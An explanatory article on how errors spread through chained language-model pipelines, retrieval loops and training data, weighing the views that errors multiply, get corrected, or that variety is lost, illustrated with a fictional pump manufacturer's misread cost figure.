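# Error propagation through chained language-model pipelines and retrieval loops

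## How one model's output becomes another's input

Error propagation is the passing of a mistake from one part of a system to the next. It can happen between language models because the text one model produces often becomes another's input. A company may run a document through four model calls in a row. A chatbot may answer from a model-written page that a search engine returned, and a developer may later collect the same page as training data. In each case, a false statement can be passed on with the rest of the text. Researchers disagree about what usually happens to it. Some expect such errors to multiply, some find that later steps correct many of them, and some think the loss of variety is a bigger problem.

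### What a language model does, and how it errs

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a large language model as a neural network that developers train on vast quantities of text to predict the next word in a sequence. To produce an answer, software runs that prediction repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word to the text each time, without looking up any facts. After this first phase of training (pretraining), developers use examples and feedback to adjust the model so that it follows instructions and makes fewer false statements (post-training).

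A model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that is false or that its sources do not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucinations statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an openly available model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays immediately after pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

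Their proof goes by way of classification. A classifier is a program that assigns each item a label from a fixed set, and a wrong label is a misclassification. Suppose that someone uses a language model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and false, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

share of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

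where δ is a measure of miscalibration that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So where true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a model that has to produce one will go wrong at roughly twice the rate at which it would mislabel them. Post-training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, which makes a guess the better bet.

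Misclassification also matters in its own right because many companies use language models to apply labels, such as spam or genuine, and refund request or technical question. Kalai and colleagues illustrate two reasons classifiers fail. The learned rule may have the wrong shape for the data, like a straight line drawn through a circular region, or the data may contain no pattern to learn. A wrong label can be harder to notice downstream than a false sentence, because if a filter marks a genuine document as spam, the next step just receives one fewer document.

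How often current models hallucinate depends a good deal on the question. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), all but the smallest model tested avoided hallucination on about 86% to 93% of items, with refusals counted as successes. Answers that called for a figure or a statistic failed 31.7% of the time on average, compared with under 9% for years and historical periods. Rates seem to be falling. In a narrow medical test, *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 made no hallucinations in June 2026, whereas OpenAI's o3 had made nine in October 2025. A wrong number in a business document is still a realistic concern, and it is a convenient example to follow.

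### Three routes, and one false figure

Tarnbeck Pumps, a fictional manufacturer, spent $45.0 million on materials in 2024 and $48.0 million in 2025. A model reads its annual report and incorrectly records the 2025 figure as $54.0 million.

Output reaches another model most quickly through a pipeline, a fixed sequence of model calls, or stages, in which each stage after the first receives text or labels from an earlier one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the basic pattern "prompt chaining" and describes a variant, "routing", in which a classifier first decides which specialised prompt will handle an input. At Tarnbeck's second stage, a model calculates that material costs grew by 20%. Its arithmetic is correct, but true growth was 6.7%. The third stage describes this as a sharp rise in costs and adds a supply shortage to explain it. The fourth stage checks the draft for consistency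 and passes it because it is consistent.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of this form for financial questions, with stages named Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer. In their illustration, a false cost figure for Boeing, $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion, is used to calculate a growth rate, which then leads to a sentence about "supply chain disruptions" in an approved report. The Reviewer had no source documents, so it could check the text only for internal consistency. If it had been given the original filing again, a step known as re-grounding, it could at least have checked the figure against the source.

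All this can happen within seconds, but many businesses don't need it to be that fast. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build deployed systems and found that 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Some of the teams they interviewed ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. They also found that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a human intervened.

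Output can also become input more slowly, after somebody publishes the Tarnbeck report. Many chatbots and search assistants now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A search step fetches documents, software adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Suppose a reader asks how fast Tarnbeck's costs are rising. The search step returns the published report, the model answers "20%", and a trade site prints the answer. Two pages now give the figure, and a third model used to check it will find it. This cycle of output, publication, search and new output is a retrieval loop.

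How fast this happens depends on how soon search engines find a page. Google tells site owners that crawling, the automated visit that precedes a listing, takes anywhere from a few days to a few weeks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates* quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that repeat visits range from several a day to one every few months. Corrections are subject to the same delays, so if the trade site deletes its article, Google may take weeks or months to detect the deletion.

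The slowest route is the training loop, in which generated text enters the data that developers use to train later models. A model that learned from the Tarnbeck pages might give $54.0 million from its trained parameters, without searching or citing a page. New versions of the leading models appear every few months. The inventory in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to November 2025, Opus 4.6 to February 2026 and Opus 4.7 to April. But release dates are weak evidence of when a developer last gathered web pages, and one base model may underlie several releases, so months to years is a reasonable estimate for the full loop. Whether a later model learns the figure at all probably depends on how often it is repeated. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, a model tends to get a number wrong if it occurs only once in the training text, but a number that the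 retrieval loop has already copied onto thirty sites is much easier to learn.

### What can happen to the error

A later stage may drop the incorrect Tarnbeck figure of $54.0 million, if the writing stage leaves material costs out of the summary. It may also repeat the figure unchanged, build on it, as it did above with a growth rate and a supply shortage, or correct it to $48.0 million. Counting these outcomes requires a rule for when a text carries an error. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of models that keep notes between turns of a conversation, gives a strict one. A text carries an error only if it states the error, necessarily assumes it or directly relies on it. A text that quotes, denies or corrects the error does not count.

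An error can grow in two ways, which call for different remedies. The 20% follows validly from a bad input, so any competent model would have produced it. The supply shortage is a new falsehood that makes the old one look reasonable. Making further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier one is usually called snowballing, a term from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, although it rejected 13 as a factor in a separate session. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards text that coheres with whatever precedes it, including the model's own mistakes.

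A pipeline can also remove an error without correcting it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the first-stage output of their pipeline, across 140 questions, and ran the later stages on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Without checks between stages, 60.7% of the false numbers remained in the final report and 26.6% were corrected. The other eighth or so presumably disappeared without a replacement. When they added automatic checks, these caught 266 of the false numbers, but in 87 of those cases the next stage removed the false number without supplying the right one. A survival rate doesn't distinguish these omissions from corrections. It also doesn't show whether an error has spread, since it counts a planted number once however many conclusions rest on it.

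All four outcomes concern accuracy, the share of statements that are true. Text can also lose variety (the range of sources, wordings, viewpoints and rare facts in it) without becoming less accurate. Suppose the first stage had read the Tarnbeck report correctly and thirty sites had then rephrased the resulting summary. Every page would be right, but all thirty would depend on one reading of the accounts, and if that reading were wrong, there would be no independent one to check it against.

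*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an experiment in which generated pages came to dominate search results while answer accuracy hardly changed. The researchers took 1,000 search questions with ten real web pages each and added generated articles one at a time, until two thirds of the pages available for each question were generated. By then, about 80% of the top ten search results were generated too. Answer accuracy started at about 68% and ended at 68% or 70%, depending on the ranking method. Accuracy held up partly because a model wrote each article by merging several of the real pages, and the merged articles were right more often than the originals (67% against 52%). The experiment also never added the generated answers back as new pages, so it covers only one pass through the loop. It does establish that a stable accuracy score is not evidence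 of healthy sources. Debates about model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on generated data, often treat the two losses as one.

### Stages and agents

Singh and Pawar call their four stages "agents", and much of the literature uses the word the same way. But the word usually suggests a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and uses "workflows" for those that follow code paths a programmer set in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly states that simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, which do not control the course of the work, "are not agents". By either standard, the Tarnbeck pipeline contains no agents, since its third stage, for example, was built with no way to choose to open the annual report.

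The term "agent" is often used loosely. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper by La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), argues that recent work on language models uses the terms of multi-agent research, a field dating to the 1980s, for systems that lack the substance behind them. In these systems, prompts script the roles, and the supposed agents often run in strict sequence. In industry, 16 of the 20 deployed "agent" systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews followed predefined workflows. Autonomy is a matter of degree, though, and a fixed pipeline may contain one stage that chooses its own searches.

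If a false figure gets through four scripted stages, the cause lies in the text and prompt each stage received, and an engineer can change both. Singh and Pawar stress that the effect they describe requires no adversary. An agent might do better than a scripted stage by going back to the source unprompted, or worse by acting on the error in ways that no designer foresaw. Studies of scripted stages cannot show which would happen, but they are the right evidence for whether errors can spread widely, and perhaps do systemic damage, when no system involved has goals of its own.

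### Before language models

Researchers worried about error propagation before language models were chained together. Until the late 2010s, most language-processing software was a pipeline. One program split text into words, another labelled each word's part of speech, a parser used those labels to work out the grammar, and further programs extracted names and facts from the parse. If the labeller took "book" in "book flights to Oslo" for a noun, the parser found no verb, and the error affected every later step. Researchers called this an error cascade. They responded by training neighbouring steps together or by passing on several ranked guesses instead of one. Large neural networks later absorbed most of the separate steps. Chained language models again pass output from one step to the next, now as fluent prose. In the pipelines that Singh and Pawar describe, this text arrives with no confidence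 scores and no record of its origin.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, described similar trouble in machine learning at large. In a "correction cascade", a team has a model for one problem, needs an answer to a slightly different one, and trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. Another team then adjusts the adjustment. Each layer comes to depend on the quirks of the layer below, until an improvement to any single model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues also warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, and of hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model can change the trades made by another firm's separate model. They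 recommended access restrictions to prevent undeclared consumers. Those can work inside a company, but the publisher of a web page has no comparable way of knowing which models will read it.

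## The case that errors multiply

People who expect errors to multiply usually start from a reliability rule decades older than language models. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all failed, although their makers had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who analysed the missile as a consultant, worked out that if a machine works only when every part works, its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. With enough parts, that product is low even if each part is good. The same rule applies to a pipeline of model calls if every stage has to be right for the final report to be right.

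### The multiplication model

Take a pipeline with n stages. The chance that all of them are right is the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability, which *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies to questions that need several steps of reasoning. It holds for any process. To get a simple formula from it, suppose that each stage is right with the same probability p, and that the stages err independently, so that success so far doesn't change the odds at the next one. Every factor is then p. If in addition nothing repairs a mistake, the whole is right only when every stage is:

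P(whole is right) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each of ten stages in a row is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), an example given in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) finds that even with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%.

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
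|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 37% appears twice because, when the error rate per step is small and its product with the number of steps is one, the chance of success is about e⁻¹, or 37%. If ε is the error rate per step, so that p = 1 − ε, then (1 − ε)ⁿ is never more than e^(−εn), and for small ε the two are nearly equal. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold therefore allows a chain only about ten times as long for the same chance of success. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, calculates how long a chain can safely be. With a 5% error rate per step and no checking, a designer who wants the final answer to be wrong at most 10% of the time can use at most two steps.

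The number of steps in a pipeline depends partly on how it is described. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the rule for "a chosen decomposition". An engineer could describe a stage that is 95% accurate as two stages that are each about 97.5% accurate, and the product would stay the same. A longer pipeline is less reliable only if the extra stages add new opportunities for error.

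Errors often multiply because a report contains many facts and each stage rewrites them. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) counts both effects. A conclusion that needs n correct facts fails if any one of them is wrong, and a fact that models interpret k times has k chances to go wrong. If five facts each go through four rewrites, and each rewrite of a fact is 99% accurate, the probability that all five stay correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

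### LeCun's version

The best-known form of the argument concerns a single model writing a single answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) joins the input for the next, so an answer of a few hundred words is already a long chain. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked at Meta, made the argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). He drew the possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. If e is the probability that any given token leaves that part, he argued, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. He concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

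Even a small error rate per token, e, greatly lowers the chance of a fully correct answer because the number of tokens, n, is so large. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%. When e is 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

LeCun acknowledged that the formula assumes errors are independent. In an interview earlier the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called this "a very strong assumption" before concluding that the drift is exponential. Fridman asked whether the truth, being well represented in the training data, might pull a model back. LeCun thought it would not. He said developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the set of possible prompts is so vast that training covers only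 a tiny part of it. This is a good reason to expect e to be high on unusual questions, but it is a weaker answer to Fridman's question of whether a model that has gone wrong can recover.

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a better reply from Razied, a defender of LeCun. Razied argues that a model predicts well when the text in front of it resembles the human writing it learned from, and that each token it adds makes the text slightly less like that writing. Suppose a model writing chess commentary states that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board. Published commentaries rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model has trained on few examples of how to continue after one, and it may go on as if the queen were gone. On this account, e rises after the first error, and the formula with a constant e is too optimistic.

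The value of e also depends on which answers belong in the correct part of LeCun's tree. If a correct answer must contain no mistakes, a single bad token makes it incorrect, and the formula gives the chance of a flawless text. But if an answer may contain a mistake and then retract it, most bad tokens leave the text within the correct part, and e is far smaller than the rate at which the model makes mistakes. Miranda accepts the algebra and treats this as the open question, to be settled by measuring how success falls with length in real systems.

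### Why an error gets harder to see

The second argument for the pessimistic view is that errors become harder to detect once text is rewritten, because rewriting removes information a later reader would need to check a claim. The product rule instead treats errors as equally visible wherever they occur.

In the Tarnbeck example, anyone with the annual report can check "$54.0 million" by looking for the number. After the second stage, the text gives growth of 20%, which appears nowhere in the accounts, so a checker has to find two figures and redo the division. After the third, it describes a sharp rise, and "sharp" has no exact value to check. Singh and Pawar say the claim passes through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. In their view, the original claim is "structurally destroyed" once it becomes part of a calculation, so they expect a check at the end of a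 pipeline to achieve little, however good the checker.

Omissions do similar damage. If the accounts give a figure "excluding discontinued operations" and a summary drops the phrase, every remaining word may be accurate, but the next stage has no sign that anything is missing. Ordinary software can also cause omissions. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines the programs that pass tool results and notes between model calls, and finds that some hand-offs "destroy evidence outright". The losses are systematic; a rule that keeps only the beginning of each document, for example, will lose the footnotes every time.

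The information needed to label a claim can be lost in the same way. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, ran political claims through three stages. The first wrote a neutral report of the claim, the second turned the report into a critical assessment, and the third chose a truth label from the assessment alone. The 500 claims in one run were spread evenly over five labels, from "pants on fire" to "mostly true", but the pipeline marked 91% of them "half-true" or "barely true". Fernandez also measured how distinct the texts for differently labelled claims remained at each stage. The neutral reports were as distinct as the original claims, but the critical assessments of true and false claims resembled each other more. The loss therefore occurred in the second stage, and rewriting alone did not cause it.

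### The data-processing inequality

A standard result in information theory makes part of this argument exact. Call the annual report X, the first stage's notes M₁ and the second stage's text M₂. If the second stage works from the notes alone, then

I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much a text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the report. This is the data-processing inequality. A stage that receives only its predecessor's output cannot add information about the source. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts it informally: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it". The loss occurs wherever different inputs lead to the same output. If the notes read "costs rose" for both $48.0 million and $54.0 million, no amount of skill will let a later stage work out which figure the report contained.

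Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to compare one model call that has all the material with a series of calls that pass messages. The intuition behind their proof is that someone with the full report could write the summary and then do exactly what its reader would do. The best possible use of the report is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of the summary.

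This result applies to ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela note that real models are not ideal. A model may overlook a figure on page 90 of a long filing but find it in a short extract, in which case the extract helps. The inequality also limits information rather than accuracy. If the first stage copies $45.0 million and $48.0 million correctly but gets the growth rate wrong, the second stage can still recalculate the rate. But without another source, no later stage can recover a figure that can't be worked out from the notes.

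### False confirmation

The last part of the pessimistic case is that a retrieval loop can make an error look independently confirmed. A reader who doubts the Tarnbeck figure searches the web and finds it on several sites. If those sites took it from the original generated report, the search has returned the same error several times. Journalists and intelligence analysts call this circular reporting or false confirmation.

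Suppose someone thinks the $54.0 million figure is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a page is four times as likely to print it if it is right. One page then moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three pages that reached the figure independently multiply the odds by four three times, to 64 to 1, or 98%. But if the second and third pages copied the first, they would print the figure whether or not it was right, so the probability should stay at 80%, even after thirty copies. A reader or a model that counts pages without knowing their origins will become nearly certain because of one misreading.

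Language models make copied errors harder to recognise as copies, because a model can rephrase a claim and omit its source. People usually guard against unreliable sources by consulting several and going with the majority, but this then favours whichever claim models have repeated most. Later models may also learn the claim in training, and then even an answer given without a search seems to confirm it.

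Models repeat true statements as readily as false ones, so copying alone doesn't make the web less accurate. The danger is greatest for obscure facts. Thousands of human-written pages give the height of Mount Everest, and a wrong figure would have to compete with them. Hardly anyone writes about the material costs of a mid-sized pump manufacturer, so the first page that does may become the source for all the others. The search experiment by Yu and colleagues made only one pass through the loop, so it could not show whether confidence builds up in this way.

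### What the view assumes

The multiplication model assumes that stages fail independently, but real stages often fail together. Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, each wrong on 5% of documents. If every stage fails on the same badly scanned documents, the pipeline succeeds on 95% of documents, and adding more such stages doesn't change that. If no two stages fail on the same document, it succeeds on only 50%. Independent failures give 60%, which is closer to the worst case. *GraphFlow* (2026) makes a similar point about software for clinics. Its measured success rate of 97.08% per call implies about 74% over ten calls, but shared outages, retries and human help could make the true figure worse or better. False confirmation, however, occurs only because the pages are not independent. Someone who holds the whole pessimistic view therefore has to treat errors as independent when estimating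 how often they arise, but as linked when explaining why nobody notices them.

The model also assumes *no repair*, and here the timing of a repair matters. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* considers a checker that examines each step before the next begins. The checker catches a share c of errors and fixes a share r of those, but it also flags a share f of correct steps and spoils a share b of the ones it flags. The accuracy of each step becomes

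p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

If p is 95%, c and r are 80%, f is 5% and b is 20%, then p′ is about 97%, and a ten-step chain succeeds 76% of the time instead of 60%. A poor enough checker makes p′ lower than p. In either case the chance of success shrinks with every added step, so a defender of the pessimistic view can reply that checking only postpones the problem.

Recovery at a later stage is a more serious difficulty for the view. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun cites in support, allows a chain that has gone wrong to return to the right path with probability at most c at each step (a different c from the checker's). If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

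sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

When c is zero, this is the multiplication model. When c is positive, the limit on success levels off at c ÷ (c + ε). With a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of recovery, the limit is about 62% after ten steps and eventually falls to about 17%. With a 50% chance of recovery, it never drops below about 91%. *Faith and Fate* considers lucky recoveries, where a wrong input happens to yield a right answer, and these are presumably rare. If models can recognise and correct earlier mistakes, c could be much larger, and long chains could still succeed.

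The arguments from lost evidence and false confirmation rest mainly on a third assumption, that there is *no fresh source*. The data-processing inequality applies only while each stage gets all its information about the report from its predecessor. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, note that pipelines work this way whenever a limit on input length or a division of roles lets only a single message through. Re-grounding ends that dependence, as does a search that reaches the annual report itself or a model that retains Tarnbeck's accounts from training. Many designs re-ground by default. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested pipelines in which every stage received the original prompt again. Hallucination scores fell along the chain, but accuracy also fell slightly.

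## The case that errors are corrected, and the case that variety is lost instead

Some researchers who reject the pessimistic view accept that models err at every step but think later steps correct enough errors to keep the total low. Others think accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a chain of models can keep giving true answers while those answers become less varied and draw on a narrower range of sources.

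### A model with repair

The recovery formula from *Faith and Fate* can also be used to follow a single claim, such as Tarnbeck's material costs for 2025, from stage to stage. Suppose that each stage turns a right claim wrong with probability e (a rate per stage here, unlike LeCun's rate per token) and repairs a wrong one with probability c. The share of wrong claims, x, stops changing when repairs balance new errors, so that cx = e(1 − x). Solving for x gives

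long-run share of wrong claims = e ÷ (e + c)

With e at 5% and c at 50%, the long-run share of wrong claims is about 9%. Each step multiplies the distance from that share by 1 − e − c, here 0.45, so the share converges quickly. After four steps, 8.7% of claims are wrong if all of them started out right, and 13% are wrong if all of them started out wrong.

| Chance of repair per step (e = 5%) | Wrong after 10 steps | Wrong after 100 steps | Long run |
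|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 38% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The two views therefore differ mainly over the size of c. In a ten-step pipeline, a small c makes little difference. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, so in those systems repair matters little unless c is several times e.

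The long-run share of wrong claims depends only on the ratio of the repair rate c to the error rate e, so a better model that halves both leaves that share unchanged. Both rates could fall together if, as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes, stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct. The lower repair rate would then offset some of the benefit of the lower error rate.

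### How often models repair a wrong answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation for a model that answers a question and then reconsiders its answer several times, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated both rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured results across various models and tasks. When they set the initial accuracy artificially high or low, the final accuracy converged to the same value, as the equation implies.

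Measured repair rates are well above zero. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 openly available models to revise their answers without new evidence. In six representative cases, the models made 1.4% to 19.1% of their right answers wrong and repaired 20.7% to 48.1% of their wrong ones. If those rates held over many rounds, the share of wrong answers would settle at about 6% to 35%. That is far from total failure, although a 35% error rate would make the output useless for most purposes.

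Even so, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang compared. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, explains how this can happen. If a share p of answers is right beforehand, an extra call improves matters only when

c > e × p ÷ (1 − p)

At 75% accuracy, a stage improves the results only if c, its chance of correcting a wrong answer, is more than three times e, its chance of making a right one wrong. At 95% accuracy, c must be more than nineteen times e, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one. A checking stage that improves a poor pipeline can therefore make a good one worse, so adding stages isn't always a good idea, even though repair limits the share of errors.

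The values of e and c are not fixed traits of a model either, so any single repair rate given for language models should be read with caution. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama repaired 32 of Mistral's 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of Llama's 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones.

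Whether a stage corrects an error probably depends most on the information it receives. The models in these experiments got the original question each time, but many pipeline stages don't get it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted an error in the first stage of a mathematics pipeline and added an inspecting stage. On two of the four models they tested, an inspector without the original problem changed no results. Giving it the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. Finding an error seems to be harder than correcting it. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often failed to locate errors that they could correct once someone pointed them out.

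The equation also assumes that a wrong claim is equally easy to repair at every stage. Singh and Pawar's account, in which a false figure gradually turns into narrative, implies that c falls along the pipeline. Reitich tested the assumption by running two operations in a row on mathematical problems and comparing the result with the one predicted from their separate rates. The two were usually close and differed by at most 13 percentage points. But the answer to a mathematical problem has the same form after every step, so the assumption is more likely to hold there than for a figure that has been reworded as "a sharp rise in costs".

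### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers can also control errors by stopping them before they reach the next step. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work if each of its parts sometimes failed. He began with a memory unit that flips to the wrong state, or back to the right one, with the same small probability in each cycle. This is the case in which e equals c, and after enough cycles the unit is as likely to be wrong as right. He called such an output irrelevant because it no longer depends on what the machine stored.

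His remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and accept the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³

For η at 5%, this is about 0.7%. The part that takes the vote can fail too, so the final result can never be more reliable than that part. Von Neumann worked out that repeated voting can hold errors down only if the voting part fails less than one time in six. If it fails 8% of the time, errors settle at about 10%. His proof for networks of any design required a failure rate under 0.73%.

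Tripling the machine at every step of a calculation 160 steps deep would take more parts than von Neumann thought there were electrons in the universe. He therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands. Between the working parts he put "restoring organs", whose only function was to bring more of a bundle's wires into agreement when most were already correct. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that making the bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable.

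All of this depends on failures being sufficiently independent. Suppose three models each misread 5% of documents, and 4% of those documents are bad scans that all three misread in the same way. The majority will be wrong on at least 4% of the documents, no matter how many more such models we add. Von Neumann mixed up the wires in each bundle to keep their errors from becoming correlated, and warned that without this step a machine might perpetuate its own mistakes. He also called his assumption of a constant, independent failure rate unrealistic.

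### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have made the run fail.

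MAKER made a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The call supplied the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the position after it. The software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

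pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When one answer in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers, requiring a three-vote lead results in a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The model then solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time, compared with almost never without voting. At that error rate, each extra vote of lead allows a task roughly a thousand times as long, so the lead needed grows slowly as tasks get longer.

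This result is consistent with the multiplication rule. MAKER had no way to repair a wrong move after passing it on, so its chance of success was still the product of a million probabilities. Voting brought each of them close enough to one for the whole chain to succeed. The result shows that a noticeable error rate per call doesn't make failure certain over a long chain.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Each position contains everything the next call needs, answers can be compared by exact match, and the prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not planning. In a smaller trial they let models decide how to divide up multiplication problems, and with enough votes the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. It is less clear how to vote on a paragraph of financial commentary, where several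 wordings may be acceptable.

The independence of errors mattered here as well. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, mainly because these tended to be wrong on the same moves. Even with this filtering, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the Tarnbeck pipeline, three readings of the annual report would correct a random slip, but not a smudged digit that the model misreads every time.

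### The case that variety is lost

The third view is that even if correction mostly works and answers stay accurate on average, models increasingly give the same answers from the same sources, and rare knowledge drops out. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) attributes the term "knowledge collapse" to Peterson (2025), who fears that people will reach human knowledge through an ever narrower set of views. It also cites Jiang and colleagues (2025) for the view that the variety of model output is static or declining. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) considers the usual predictions of model collapse overstated, but it too treats the loss of diversity as a real and present problem.

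Variety can be lost even when every statement is true. Suppose that 90 of 100 engineers blame a certain pump fault on a worn seal and ten blame a rare defect in the casing. If a hundred people ask a model that always gives the most likely answer, it will tell all of them to check the seal. That is good advice for most of them, but if they all publish it, none of the hundred new pages will mention the casing defect. Facts can also be lost by chance. If one document in a hundred mentions a fact, a random sample of 100 documents will miss it 37% of the time. A model that has only the sample cannot recover the fact, so c is zero for lost knowledge until somebody returns to the original source.

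Such losses barely change average scores. If 1% of questions concern rare topics and accuracy on those falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' search experiment, accuracy stayed near 68% while generated pages came to dominate the search results.

A system with less variety may be fragile because people usually discover errors by finding a source that disagrees. Imagine three assistants that are each wrong on one question in twenty. If they err independently, all three are wrong on only one question in 8,000, and a user who asks all three will notice a conflict on nearly every other question that any of them gets wrong. If they all rely on one source, all three are wrong on the same one question in twenty, and no disagreement alerts the user. Testing each assistant separately would show the same accuracy in both cases.

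Loss of variety can undo correction, because voting needs independent failures and re-grounding needs an original that someone can still find. If c fell from 50% to 5% because the independent sources had disappeared, the long-run share of wrong claims would rise from 9% to 50%, even if no model became more error-prone. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, for keeping a variety of models.

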